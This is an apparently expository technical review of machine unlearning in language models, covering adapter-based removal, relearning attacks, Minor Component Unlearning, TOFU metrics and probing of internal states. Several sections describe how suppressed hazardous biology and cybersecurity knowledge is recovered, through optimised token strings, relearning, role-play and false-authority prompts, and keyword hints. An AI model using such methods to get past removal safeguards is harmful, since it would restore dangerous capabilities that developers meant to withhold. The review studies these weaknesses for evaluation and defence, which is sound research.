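The robustness test was an automated search for a string of tokens that would make the model answer a hazardous question. The search succeeded on the original model within 200 steps but failed on the ELM model even after more than 5,000.

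As a further test of innocence, they trained linear probes to pick the right answers from the model's internal states. The probes did little better than guessing at any layer, but the same was true for RMU. Arditi and Chughtai recovered most of the biology score that Zephyr had lost to RMU, so a model can pass this probing test while still holding most of the knowledge.

On hazardous text, ELM also made the model's vectors abnormal in the early layers, although their lengths returned to normal by the middle layers. The adapters may therefore interfere with recall in the four layers they change. Any facts stored in the other layers would still be in the weights.

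More training on the forget texts raised the biology score from 29.7% to 42.2%, over a third of the way back to the original. The cybersecurity score rose only from 27.2% to 29.4%. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that erased knowledge can return but is harder to bring back. Without a figure for a retain model, it's hard to tell how much of the gain was recovered knowledge and how much was new learning. It's also hard to tell whether the low rank made any difference, because there is no figure for ELM with full fine-tuning.

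### Less damage, and usually less removal

Gandikota and colleagues compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning before any relearning. When ELM used full fine-tuning on the same layers, it lowered the biology score further, to 25.4%, but MMLU fell to 45.2%. The model's conversation quality score fell from 7.3 out of 10 to 3.4 with full fine-tuning, compared with 7.1 with adapters.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found the same pattern with a very different loss. BLADE makes the model's next-token predictions on the forget texts more uncertain until their uncertainty reaches 70% of the maximum. Between these steps, it trains on the retain set to repair any damage. In the Harry Potter experiment, the version with adapters scored 0.110 on questions about the forgotten books and 0.658 on questions about the retained ones. With full fine-tuning, the scores were 0.002 and 0.306.

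A retain model scored 0.303 on the same questions, presumably because it could answer some of them from other knowledge. Both versions scored well below that, so the lower forget score of full fine-tuning doesn't mean that it removed the knowledge more deeply. BLADE also sometimes responds to forgotten subjects with strings of nonsense. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider this preferable to a plausible wrong answer, but a model that had never seen the material wouldn't do it.

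Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied models that process images as well as text. They invented 1,000 people with generated faces and details such as birthplaces and salaries, taught these to a model, and then trained it to answer "I don't know" about some of them. This training included only a small sample of the people the model was meant to remember. With full fine-tuning, the model lost almost everything it should have kept, with scores of about 0.1 or lower, but with adapters it didn't. Models easily overgeneralise refusal, and the adapters seem to have limited this.

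These three comparisons are good evidence that adapters protect other knowledge, at least under the settings the researchers chose. They are weaker evidence about the effect of rank itself, because a learning rate that suits an adapter can be far too high for full fine-tuning, and weaker full fine-tuning might have done as little damage. The ELM and BLADE comparisons also each include only one version of full fine-tuning.

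Liu and colleagues claim that adapters make unlearning more robust as well as less damaging. Their method, LUNE, trains adapters on false or contradictory answers, such as "The capital of France is Lyon" or "The capital of France is not Paris". Across four sets of facts, LUNE suppressed the target answer on 88.5 to 91.8% of direct prompts, compared with 85.1 to 89.0% for full fine-tuning. On reworded prompts, LUNE suppressed it 79.4 to 83.9% of the time, and full fine-tuning 76.0 to 80.2%. LUNE also kept more of the model's general ability on all four sets.

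In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with adapters for an earlier method that, like LUNE, trains only on negative examples. This time full fine-tuning did better on all four sets of facts and all four measures, usually by one or two percentage points. LUNE's advantage therefore probably comes more from its choice of examples and settings than from its low-rank adapters.

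Liu and colleagues use "robustness" to mean resistance to reworded prompts and to membership inference, which tries to determine whether particular text was in the training data. They didn't test relearning or examine the model's internal states. The training objective also gives little reason to expect deep removal. A model can learn to say "Lyon" without losing its link between France and Paris, and learning to say "not Paris" may even reinforce that link.

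A moderate adapter rank seems to be enough to satisfy the losses used for removal, though very small adapters can evidently be too weak. Gandikota and colleagues found no clear trend across ranks, with lower ranks doing about as well as higher ones. In the LUNE experiments, suppression improved between ranks 2 and 16 and then levelled off. It remains open whether a higher rank would make the removal harder to reverse.

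### The directions that change and recover first

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues investigated why removed knowledge returns so easily. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on forget texts about cybersecurity and recorded the output vectors of each layer's MLP. They analyzed these with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions captured the vast majority of the variation. Xiao and colleagues call these the dominant components and the rest the minor components.

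They recorded the vectors again after unlearning and once more after relearning. For relearning, they trained the model on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the other 20%, so the training didn't supply the tested answers. For each direction, they calculated what share of the total change from unlearning lay along it and how much of that change relearning reversed:

recovery ratio = (position after unlearning − position after relearning) / (position after unlearning − original position)

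If the vector's position along some direction goes from 10 to 2 during unlearning and back to 9 during relearning, the ratio is (2 − 9) / (2 − 10), or 0.875.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor components. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, a loss that turns the MLP outputs on forget texts away from their original directions.

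Xiao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Each training example moves the weights according to the vectors it produces. Texts on one subject share the dominant components, so their effects on these add up. The minor components carry details that differ from text to text, so their effects are weaker and tend to cancel. If σₖ² is the variance along direction k, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant, then

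recovery ratio of direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, this predicts that when relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the higher-variance direction, it will have reversed only about 3% along the other. The derivation assumes that the network is approximately linear around its starting weights and that the relearning texts have the same dominant components as the forget texts.

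Some of the concentration in dominant components is expected, because the vectors vary most there. Shrinking every vector's deviation from the average by a tenth, for example, would put most of the change along those components. The difference in recovery is more informative, though the ratio becomes unreliable when unlearning has barely changed the vectors along a component.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the analysis with adapters of rank 8, 16, 32 and 64 for all four losses. At every rank, the dominant components again changed most and recovered best, as they had under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in any direction, yet most of its effect on the model's internal states fell along a few directions. The concentration must therefore come largely from the texts and the way training uses them, rather than from a cap on rank.

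But these ratios are for individual directions. Xiao and colleagues don't report how much accuracy returned at each rank, and two models could share this pattern even if one recovered far more of its knowledge than the other.

### Training that avoids the dominant components

Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), changes what the loss measures. Before computing the loss, it removes the average direction and the largest principal components from each internal vector h:

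h_minor = h − Σ (h·vₖ)vₖ

where the sum runs over the K directions to remove. Changes along those directions no longer count towards the loss, so training has to work mainly on the minor components. Xiao and colleagues removed 32 directions for cybersecurity and 8 for biology.

They also combined MCU with CIR, an older technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates instead. SAM is a training technique meant to make unlearning hold up when the weights change slightly. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions. The original model scored 57.6% in cybersecurity and 64.0% in biology.

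| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 29.0% | 69.0% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
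| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

CIR achieved most of the improvement. MCU made little difference alone but reduced the recovery further when added to CIR. Adding SAM to CIR worked better than adding MCU in cybersecurity but worse in biology. Combining CIR and MCU did almost no damage to general knowledge, with MMLU scores of 64.7% and 64.5% compared with 65.1% originally.

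The best evidence for this explanation is a control experiment. Xiao and colleagues kept CIR and removed the same number of directions from the loss, but chose them from the middle of the ranking or at random. After relearning, cybersecurity accuracy was 36.9% with middle directions and 37.6% with random ones, compared with 31.6% with the dominant ones. In biology, the figures were 29.3%, 29.7% and 26.4%, respectively. The choice of directions therefore seems to matter. MCU also kept its advantage when they compared models that had almost equal accuracy before relearning.

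The sizes of these effects are less certain. The test sets were small: a fifth of the material, or only about 40 questions in cybersecurity and 29 in biology. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of directions partly by how well the model resisted relearning, although in cybersecurity every setting from 2 to 32 gave similar results. They tested MCU against relearning but not against jailbreaks or rounding the weights.

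### How much of the shallowness comes from rank

Removal can be shallow even when the update isn't low-rank. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, gradient ascent had no limit on rank, yet relearning raised cybersecurity accuracy from 25.1% to 57.0%, almost exactly its level before removal. MEMIT's high-rank edits are also easy to reverse. Changing the training had a much larger effect than rank did. With CIR and MCU, accuracy after relearning was 31.6%, compared with 55.8% for the same basic loss without them.

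Low rank may make removal even shallower. BLADE's composite score for forgetting and retained ability fell by 69% on average after one pass of further training on the forget set, compared with 61% for PDU, which doesn't use adapters. The difference is small, and the two methods also use different losses, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rank. The minimum-cut experiments with adapters are also inconclusive on this point.

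Most of the shallowness found so far therefore seems to come from training objectives that models can satisfy without losing the knowledge. The adapter's low rank probably contributes less, but nobody has measured its effect precisely. It could matter more for broad subjects, where the values to delete may occupy many more directions than the adapter can change.

A direct test would apply one loss to the same model at several ranks, from very low to full, tuning the learning rate for each. It would compare versions that had forgotten equally well with equal damage to other abilities, then train each on related facts and measure how much of the forgotten material left out of that training returned. Giving a retain model the same training would show how much of that apparent recovery was new learning. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025), from the LUNE team, comes fairly close by plotting a relearning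 measure for ranks 2 to 16. But the higher-rank models had also forgotten more, so the models didn't start relearning from the same point, and the plot doesn't include full fine-tuning.

The test should include MCU as well as the standard losses. Xiao and colleagues suggest that MCU suits adapters as well as it suits full fine-tuning, because both kinds of training concentrate their changes in the dominant components. However, there are only a few dominant components and thousands of minor ones, so a rank-16 adapter may have enough directions for ordinary unlearning but too few for MCU, which relies on the minor components. If so, rank would start to matter only once the objective had improved.

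## Testing removal through the model's answers

Most tests of removal ask the model questions and score its answers. These tests take little compute, don't require access to the model's weights, and measure what an ordinary user would notice. But the usual scores can overstate how completely the knowledge was removed, and sometimes they understate it.

### Scoring an answer

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced several of these scores and a benchmark of the same name. The benchmark contains 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, all generated by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since these people don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. Making a retain model requires only one more fine-tuning run, which leaves out the authors to be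 forgotten.

The simplest score is accuracy on the forget set, the share of questions the model gets right. It suits multiple-choice tests like WMDP. For open questions, researchers often use the probability of the correct answer a to question q, adjusted for its length:

P(a|q)^(1/|a|)

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the answer, so the score is a kind of average probability per token. Without this adjustment, long answers would seem partly forgotten even when each token is likely. For example, an answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a total probability of only 12%.

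A model's output probabilities can reveal knowledge that its most likely answer does not. If a model gives a refusal a 51% chance and the truth 49%, its most likely response is the refusal, but about half of randomly sampled responses would contain the truth.

ROUGE-L recall scores the text that the model writes. It finds the longest sequence of words that the response shares with the correct answer, in the same order but not necessarily side by side, and divides its length by the number of words in the correct answer. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a response with the wrong facts can still score high. One TOFU author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, has a father who is a florist and a mother who is a game developer. An unlearned model said they were an architect and a journalist, in a sentence with the same structure as the correct answer.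 Both facts are wrong, but the response shares 11 of the correct answer's 14 words, for a score of 0.79.

Models that have never seen the authors therefore don't score zero. Before any fine-tuning on TOFU, Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 and Phi-1.5 scored 0.44. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores detect knowledge by training 30 models on the forget set in various forms and 30 on similar data without it. With ROUGE, a randomly chosen model with the knowledge had a 79% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen one without it, compared with 50% by chance.

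### Truth ratio and forget quality

The truth ratio asks whether the model still prefers the truth to similar falsehoods:

truth ratio = (average over wrong answers w of P(w|q)^(1/|w|)) / P(c|q)^(1/|c|)

Here c is a paraphrase of the correct answer. Maini and colleagues paraphrase it because fine-tuning on one wording inflates the probability of that exact wording. GPT-4 wrote five wrong answers to each question by changing the fact and keeping the sentence structure.

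One TOFU author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. Suppose a model gives the correct genre a probability of 0.6 per token, and five wrong genres 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answers average 0.24, so the truth ratio is 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4. A model that knew nothing about Montenegro would give all the genres about equal probability, so its ratio would be near 1. If unlearning divides all six probabilities by ten, the correct answer falls to 0.06, which looks like forgetting, but the truth ratio is still 0.4. The truth ratio can therefore detect a simple kind of suppression that the probability score misses.

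Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a retain model. Let F_U(x) be the share of forget-set questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and F_R(x) the same share for the retain model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two sets of numbers, finds the largest gap between them:

D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. With n questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

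forget quality ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

If half of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.6, compared with a fifth of the retain model's, and the gap is no larger at any other value, then D is 0.3. For two forgotten authors, n is 40 and forget quality is 2 exp(−3.6), or about 0.055. That is just above 0.05, the usual threshold for calling two sets different. For 20 authors, n is 400 and forget quality is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. With the same D, the unlearned model therefore passes on 40 questions and fails on 400. A high score means that the test found no clear difference, which is weak evidence that the models match when the test used only 40 questions.

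The measure gives sensible results in the obvious cases. Maini and colleagues got values from 0.77 to 0.99 when they compared retain models with each other on forgotten authors, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a model trained on all the authors. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) checked 13 scores on a model that handles both images and text, and ranks this test first at separating models with the knowledge from models without it. However, the test was less reliable than the plain truth ratio when researchers altered the models afterwards.

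But Maini and colleagues warn that a model reduced to gibberish may also get a good forget quality, because it may find true and false answers equally unlikely, just as a retain model finds them about equally likely. They therefore report forget quality together with a score for the model's remaining abilities. The test also compares the two sets of ratios as a whole, so it wouldn't detect that the models had the same ratios on different questions.

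The score also depends on which wording of an answer is tested. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget two authors. Forget quality rose from about 2 × 10⁻²¹ to 9 × 10⁻⁶, yet the model still recited some of the answers word for word. Even the higher score clearly fails the test, but the rise shows that the score can improve hugely with little or no forgetting. When Cho and colleagues scored the original wording instead of the paraphrase, the failure was much more obvious.

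Their alternative samples 100 responses to each question from the unlearned model and 100 from the retain model, instead of using fixed answers, and measures how much less probability each model assigns to the other's responses than to its own. This can distinguish a model that has learned an unusual way of not answering from one that never learned the information. By this measure, many unlearning methods left the model further from the retain model than it had been before unlearning.

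### Detecting whether a text was in the training data

One common form of membership inference looks at the least likely tokens in a text, because a text the model has trained on tends to contain fewer very unlikely tokens. The PrivLeak score compares how well such a test picks out the forgotten examples with how well it does on a retain model. The ideal score is zero, because forgotten text can be identified whether the model assigns it unusually low or unusually high probability.

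This suits privacy requests, where the question may be whether a company used someone's records. It is less dependable as a test of knowledge. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, PrivLeak for RMU was −30 after forgetting two authors, −10 after ten and +15 after twenty. Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that had passed on PrivLeak failed after its weights were rounded to lower precision. A membership test called Min-K%++ came last overall in *Open-MMUnlearning*.

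### Four reasons for a low score

A model may score badly on the forget set because it lacks the facts, refuses to give them, produces nonsense, or fails only at the kind of question in the test, and the score alone does not distinguish these cases.

Nonsense is the easiest to spot, provided someone reads the answers. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, describes a test by the team behind the refusal adapters for models that process images. After applying an existing unlearning method, the team asked the model which city a person lived in, and it repeated one word over and over. It gave the same word when asked about the hair colour in the person's photo, a question that requires no memory. The team's leader pointed out that a model may get an excellent forgetting score even when it can barely speak.

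Refusals caused similar trouble in an early evaluation by Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*. They tested RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, using only the models' answers. They tuned both methods until accuracy on four-option questions fell below 20%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so lack of knowledge can't explain the low accuracy, which arose because the models often didn't choose an option.

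The most extreme case was Llama 3 8B after LLMU, which scored 1.0% on cybersecurity. It got 51% of the questions it answered right, so it must have answered only about 2% of the full set. Doshi and Stickland then tried rewording the questions, translating them, and putting solved examples on other subjects before them. The best of these methods raised the score to 17.8%, still below the rate expected from random guessing.

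With the new prompt, the share of questions answered rose to about 38%, and 47% of those answers were right, about the same as the original model's accuracy. So the prompt seems to have made the model more willing to answer. The model may have answered mainly the questions it found easy, which would inflate its accuracy. With RMU, by contrast, Llama 3's accuracy on the hazardous biology questions it answered was 30% both before and after the best change of prompt, hardly better than guessing. That fits RMU's method, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text instead of teaching it to refuse.

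### The same fact in another format

A model may also have learned to fail at only one kind of question. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested this on facts about 200 real people, such as Stephen King. They used four formats: plain questions, the same questions with an instruction to spell the answer one character at a time, fill-in-the-blank questions, and multiple-choice questions on the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank ones. The table shows the average probability that Llama 3 8B assigned to the correct answer.

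| Training | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Refusals | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals preferred to true answers | 23.5% | 56.3% | 68.3% | 37.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% |
| NPO | 24.5% | 36.1% | 57.5% | 35.1% |

Training on refusals used plain questions, so it worked best on those and had almost no effect on multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary text about each person, and their effects carried over better from plain questions to fill-in-the-blank questions. They still worked less well when the model had to answer with tokens that the training hadn't made less likely, such as the letter of an option or the separate characters of a name.

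Ye and colleagues report these results as percentage reductions, such as 49% for gradient ascent on blanks and 20% on multiple choice. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the two tests, because a model without the knowledge would still give the right letter a probability of about 25%. Gradient ascent lowered the multiple-choice score by 14 of the 46 points between the original score and 25%, or about 31%. Refusal training lowered it by only 4 points, so it failed on multiple choice by either measure.

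Part of the explanation is that the model had largely learned to refuse a type of question, whoever it was about. Refusal training also cut the probability of correct answers about people the model was supposed to remember, by 48% on plain questions but by only 5% on multiple choice. The question format also mattered for the models trained to forget hacking, 新智元 reported.

Ye and colleagues propose a rank-one edit, much like ROME's, that makes the model treat one name as another and so answer questions about Stephen King with facts about Donald Trump. On Llama 3, it beat the other four methods in every format. But the right letter still had a probability of 54% on multiple-choice questions, so its success depended a good deal on the format.

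### Pointing the model to its keywords

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tried to recover answers without changing the format. They first measured how much each token in a question contributes to an answer:

contribution of a token = log-probability of the answer with the token − log-probability without it

The keywords are the tokens with the largest contributions. After unlearning, a model tended to rely on the same keywords as before when it still answered correctly and on different ones when it answered wrongly. On questions about news articles, the keywords were similar enough to count as unchanged in 70% of the cases the model still got right and 35% of those it got wrong.

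Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on keywords. Their measurement doesn't quite show this, because after unlearning they calculated how much each word contributed to whatever answer the model now gave. A different answer would probably draw on different words anyway, so the change in keywords may be a result of the model's failure to give its original answer rather than the cause.

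Their recovery experiment doesn't depend on that explanation. They took questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong, and added an instruction to focus on some of the original keywords. Across six unlearning methods, this recovered an average of 51% of the answers about news, 31% of those about the Harry Potter books and 54% of those on WMDP biology. Sampling many responses at random, without the added instruction, recovered 34%, 15% and 31%.

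The added text contained only words from the question, so the model couldn't have copied the answer from it. This makes it better evidence than the openings that brought back edited facts by naming them. But Zhang and colleagues gave the model several chances at each question by trying different combinations of keywords. On a four-option test, three independent guesses include the right answer 58% of the time, so the WMDP result could be mostly luck. The attempts weren't independent, but without a model that never had the knowledge to compare against, nobody can tell how much luck contributed.

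Correct answers to the open questions about news are less likely to be luck, though some of them could be guessed too. For example, when asked what pay rise Scottish health workers had accepted, one model answered 6.5% before unlearning and 7% after. A model that never saw the article might guess 6.5% within a few tries.

### Near-perfect scores and 75% leakage

Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, published their study in August 2026, and Microsoft Research presented it in a November blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two work only through the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. The other four are NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO trains the model away from the true answer and towards plausible alternatives.

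The researchers then stress-tested those four with the 40 questions about two forgotten authors. A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, from plain rewording and multiple choice to role-play and false claims of authority, and revised the ones that failed. A third model, the judge, scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed on a scale from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

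| Method | Forget quality, two authors | Responses that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not reported | 87.5% |

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 reached a forget quality of even 0.05 on two authors. These models are close to perfect by that standard, but judged by the leakage rate, unlearning had achieved very little.

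How little NPO removed depends on the leakage rate of a model never trained on data about the authors, which the study doesn't include. If that rate were 10%, NPO would have closed about a fifth of the gap between full knowledge and none; if it were 60%, more than half.

A rate well above zero seems likely. GPT-4 chose each author's name to fit a birthplace, gender and year of birth, so some answers can be guessed from the name. The study's main example of a leak is SimNPO outputting that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and another leaked answer is that he is male. Repeated attempts also raise the leakage rate of any model, including one that is only guessing.

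The threshold of 0.2 makes this worse. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with ROUGE-L, and untrained models score 0.36 to 0.44 on ROUGE-L. The two scales aren't identical, but it looks like a response can easily pass 0.2 just by having the right form. The judge gave the architect and journalist example 0.74. When one of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, the judge had called seven of them leaks and was right about five. It had also missed a real leak, which it scored 0.19.

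Some evidence suggests that guessing doesn't explain all the leaks. The judge's scores for the same question and prompt style were almost unrelated between methods, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.29. If the leaks came mainly from questions with obvious answers, the same questions should have leaked under every method. However, noise in the scores could also produce correlations this low.

The answers themselves are better evidence. An AltPO model named the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award, and an NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's parents, an artist and a sociologist, had influenced his writing. A model without that training would be very unlikely to produce either. So models with a forget quality of 0.919 still retained some knowledge, even if the 75% figure overstates how often it appeared in their answers.

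It's less clear that clever prompting caused the leaks. Prompts that simply asked for a full factual answer produced leaks 77.5 to 82.5% of the time, more than the average for three of the four methods. The study doesn't give the judge's scores for the original questions alone, so both the measure and the type of question differ in the table's comparison. The models might have leaked nearly as often on the original questions.

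Plain translations of the questions into seven other languages produced leaks only 3% of the time, but the measure may have missed some. An answer counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct answer in Arabic would share almost no words with them and so wouldn't be counted. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all had a leak rate of zero, while German had 10%.

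The approximate formula suggests that the two prompt-based methods came closer to the retain model as the forget set grew from 40 questions to 400. Calculated from the forget quality scores, the largest gap D shrank from about 0.22 to 0.14 for the first method and from 0.20 to 0.12 for the second. Gupta and colleagues conclude instead that both methods break down as the forget set grows, because forget quality fell from 0.27 to 0.001 for the first and from 0.41 to 0.006 for the second. But those scores fell because the test is far more sensitive with 400 questions.

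### If a model passed everything

An output test can prove that a fact is still in the model if the model produces it and neither the prompt nor guessing can explain the answer. A pass is weaker evidence of removal, because it covers only the prompts that someone tried. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts brings a fact back, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of prompts of that kind would. But an attacker chooses prompts deliberately and can keep trying until one works.

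Even unlimited testing of a model's answers wouldn't prove that knowledge had been erased. Suppose a developer puts the original model and a retain model in one file, with a switch that always selects the retain model. The combined system answers every prompt with the same probabilities as the retain model, so it passes tests of accuracy, ROUGE, forget quality and membership inference. But the file still contains all the original weights, and anyone who has it can flip the switch to use the original model.

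Nobody unlearns that way on purpose, but a few neurons in the late layers that cancel an answer have a similar but less precise effect. Passing every possible output test would be enough only while the developer kept the weights private.

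## Testing removal through the model's internal states

Anyone with an unlearned model's weights can run it on text about the forgotten subject and examine the vectors its layers produce. This can expose a model whose late neurons cancel an answer that earlier layers still retrieve. But each vector is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers, and most methods of inferring knowledge from them can find a fact the model lacks or miss one it has.

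### How much the model has changed

The weakest tests don't look for any particular fact. They only compare two models, such as an unlearned model and the original.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares one layer at a time, using the vectors that both models produce for the same texts. For each model, researchers subtract the average vector and then fill a table with the dot products of every pair of texts. The table shows which texts the model represents in similar ways. If K and L are the two models' tables,

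CKA = (sum of Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ) / √(sum of Kᵢⱼ² × sum of Lᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if one table is a constant multiple of the other and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves the dot products unchanged, so two models can score 1 even if they store the same information in different directions.

Removing a single fact hardly changes the centered kernel alignment (CKA) score between the original and edited models. Suppose 99% of the variation between texts lies along one direction, and the other 1% lies along a separate direction that carries the fact. Deleting the second direction gives a CKA of 99/√(99² + 1²), or about 0.99995. A change in writing style could lower the score a lot without removing any facts.

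Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)²

Fisher information is calculated from a set of texts and gives one number per weight. These numbers depend partly on how likely the answer already is, so high values don't reliably show where knowledge is stored. The derivative of log p("polonium") with respect to polonium's score is 1 − p. If the model gives polonium a probability of 99%, the derivative is 0.01. If late neurons push the probability down to 1%, the derivative is 0.99, and its square is almost 10,000 times as large. Suppression alone can therefore change Fisher values greatly without changing the layers that recall polonium.

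### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe is a small classifier used to test whether a model's internal vectors contain specific information. Researchers run the model on texts with known answers, save the vectors from one layer, and train the probe to predict the answers from them, without changing the model's weights. If the probe does well on texts it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain enough information to work out the answers. The model may still lack the fact being tested, because the probe was trained on correct answers and could have learned the missing link from them.

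*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration. The researchers made image classifiers forget whole classes of pictures, such as aeroplanes. They then froze everything except the last layer and trained a new last layer, the probe, on pictures from all the classes, including the forgotten one. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard picture collections with 10 and 100 classes. The table shows how many pictures of one forgotten class each network identified with its own last layer and with the probe.

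| Network | CIFAR-10, own last layer | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, own last layer | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 0.2% | 72.4% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 67.2% |
| Never trained on the class | 0.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% |

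In the last row, a network that had never seen the forgotten class reached 77.4% on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 such a network even beat the original. Without this comparison, all three methods would seem to have failed. Gao and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to features that transfer between classes. A network that can tell birds from ships has probably learned features for wings and sky, which the probe can combine into "aeroplane". Only accuracy above that of the network that never saw the class is therefore evidence of surviving knowledge. In the table, the only such evidence is the 15 extra points for random labels on CIFAR-10.

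In a more persuasive experiment from the same study, Gao and colleagues reran the unlearning methods but let them change only the last layer. With random labels, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was again zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, compared with 92.9% when the whole network could change. The features were identical to those of the original network, yet the outputs showed just as much forgetting.

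Gao and colleagues also propose a remedy that ties each class's output weights to the average feature vector for that class. With one method, it lowered the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31%. They count scores below that of the retrained network, which never saw the class, as an improvement. But the goal is usually to match that network, so scoring far below it also misses the goal. The treated network's own last layer also still identified 13% of the forgotten pictures.

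*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) recommends comparing a probe's accuracy with a null, the accuracy expected without the knowledge. For unlearning, the obvious null is the same probe's accuracy on a retain model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes forgotten CIFAR-10 classes as recoverable at probe accuracies as low as 70%, which is below the 77% that Gao's team found for a network that had never seen the class. The two studies may have trained their probes differently, but 70% alone is little evidence that a network has kept the knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* calls probing a sanity check, not a complete account.

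The same problem arises with language models. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that linear probes could still detect forgotten data in unlearned models. They count information found only in the original model's vectors as unlearned, and information shared by both models' vectors as residual. The residual information correlated with how easily known attacks could reconstruct the data, so it isn't just noise. But a retain model could also share some of this information with the original, and comparing only the original and unlearned models can't account for that.

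*Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix It* (2026) replaces the classifier with a decoder at each layer that writes out full answers. It found that models unlearned on the TOFU, WMDP and MUSE benchmarks mostly kept the knowledge in their internal vectors. The paper calls the decoder a strictly stronger measure of leakage than a classifier. It can certainly extract more, but a larger decoder can also learn more by itself. Testing it on held-out questions prevents it from memorising those answers, but it can still learn what answers to such questions usually look like.

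Low probe accuracy does not guarantee removal either, since RMU passed the probing test of Gandikota and colleagues but left much of the knowledge in place.

### Reading internal vectors as words

The logit lens requires no training. It applies the model's own last matrix directly to the vector from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between, to get a score for every token. If "polonium" ranks near the top in the middle layers of a model that outputs "I don't know", that information must have come from the model itself.

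However, training fitted the last matrix to the last layer's vectors, and earlier layers may encode the same information in other directions. Suppose the last matrix scores polonium along (1,0) and America along (0,1). If unlearning turns a middle-layer vector from (4,0) to (0,4), and a later layer turns it back, the lens will rank America first at the middle layer even though the model can still produce polonium. The lens can also make a fact seem present when the model is only predicting a likely word from context, since any text about Curie and radioactivity makes "polonium" more likely. The results should therefore again be compared with those from a retain model.

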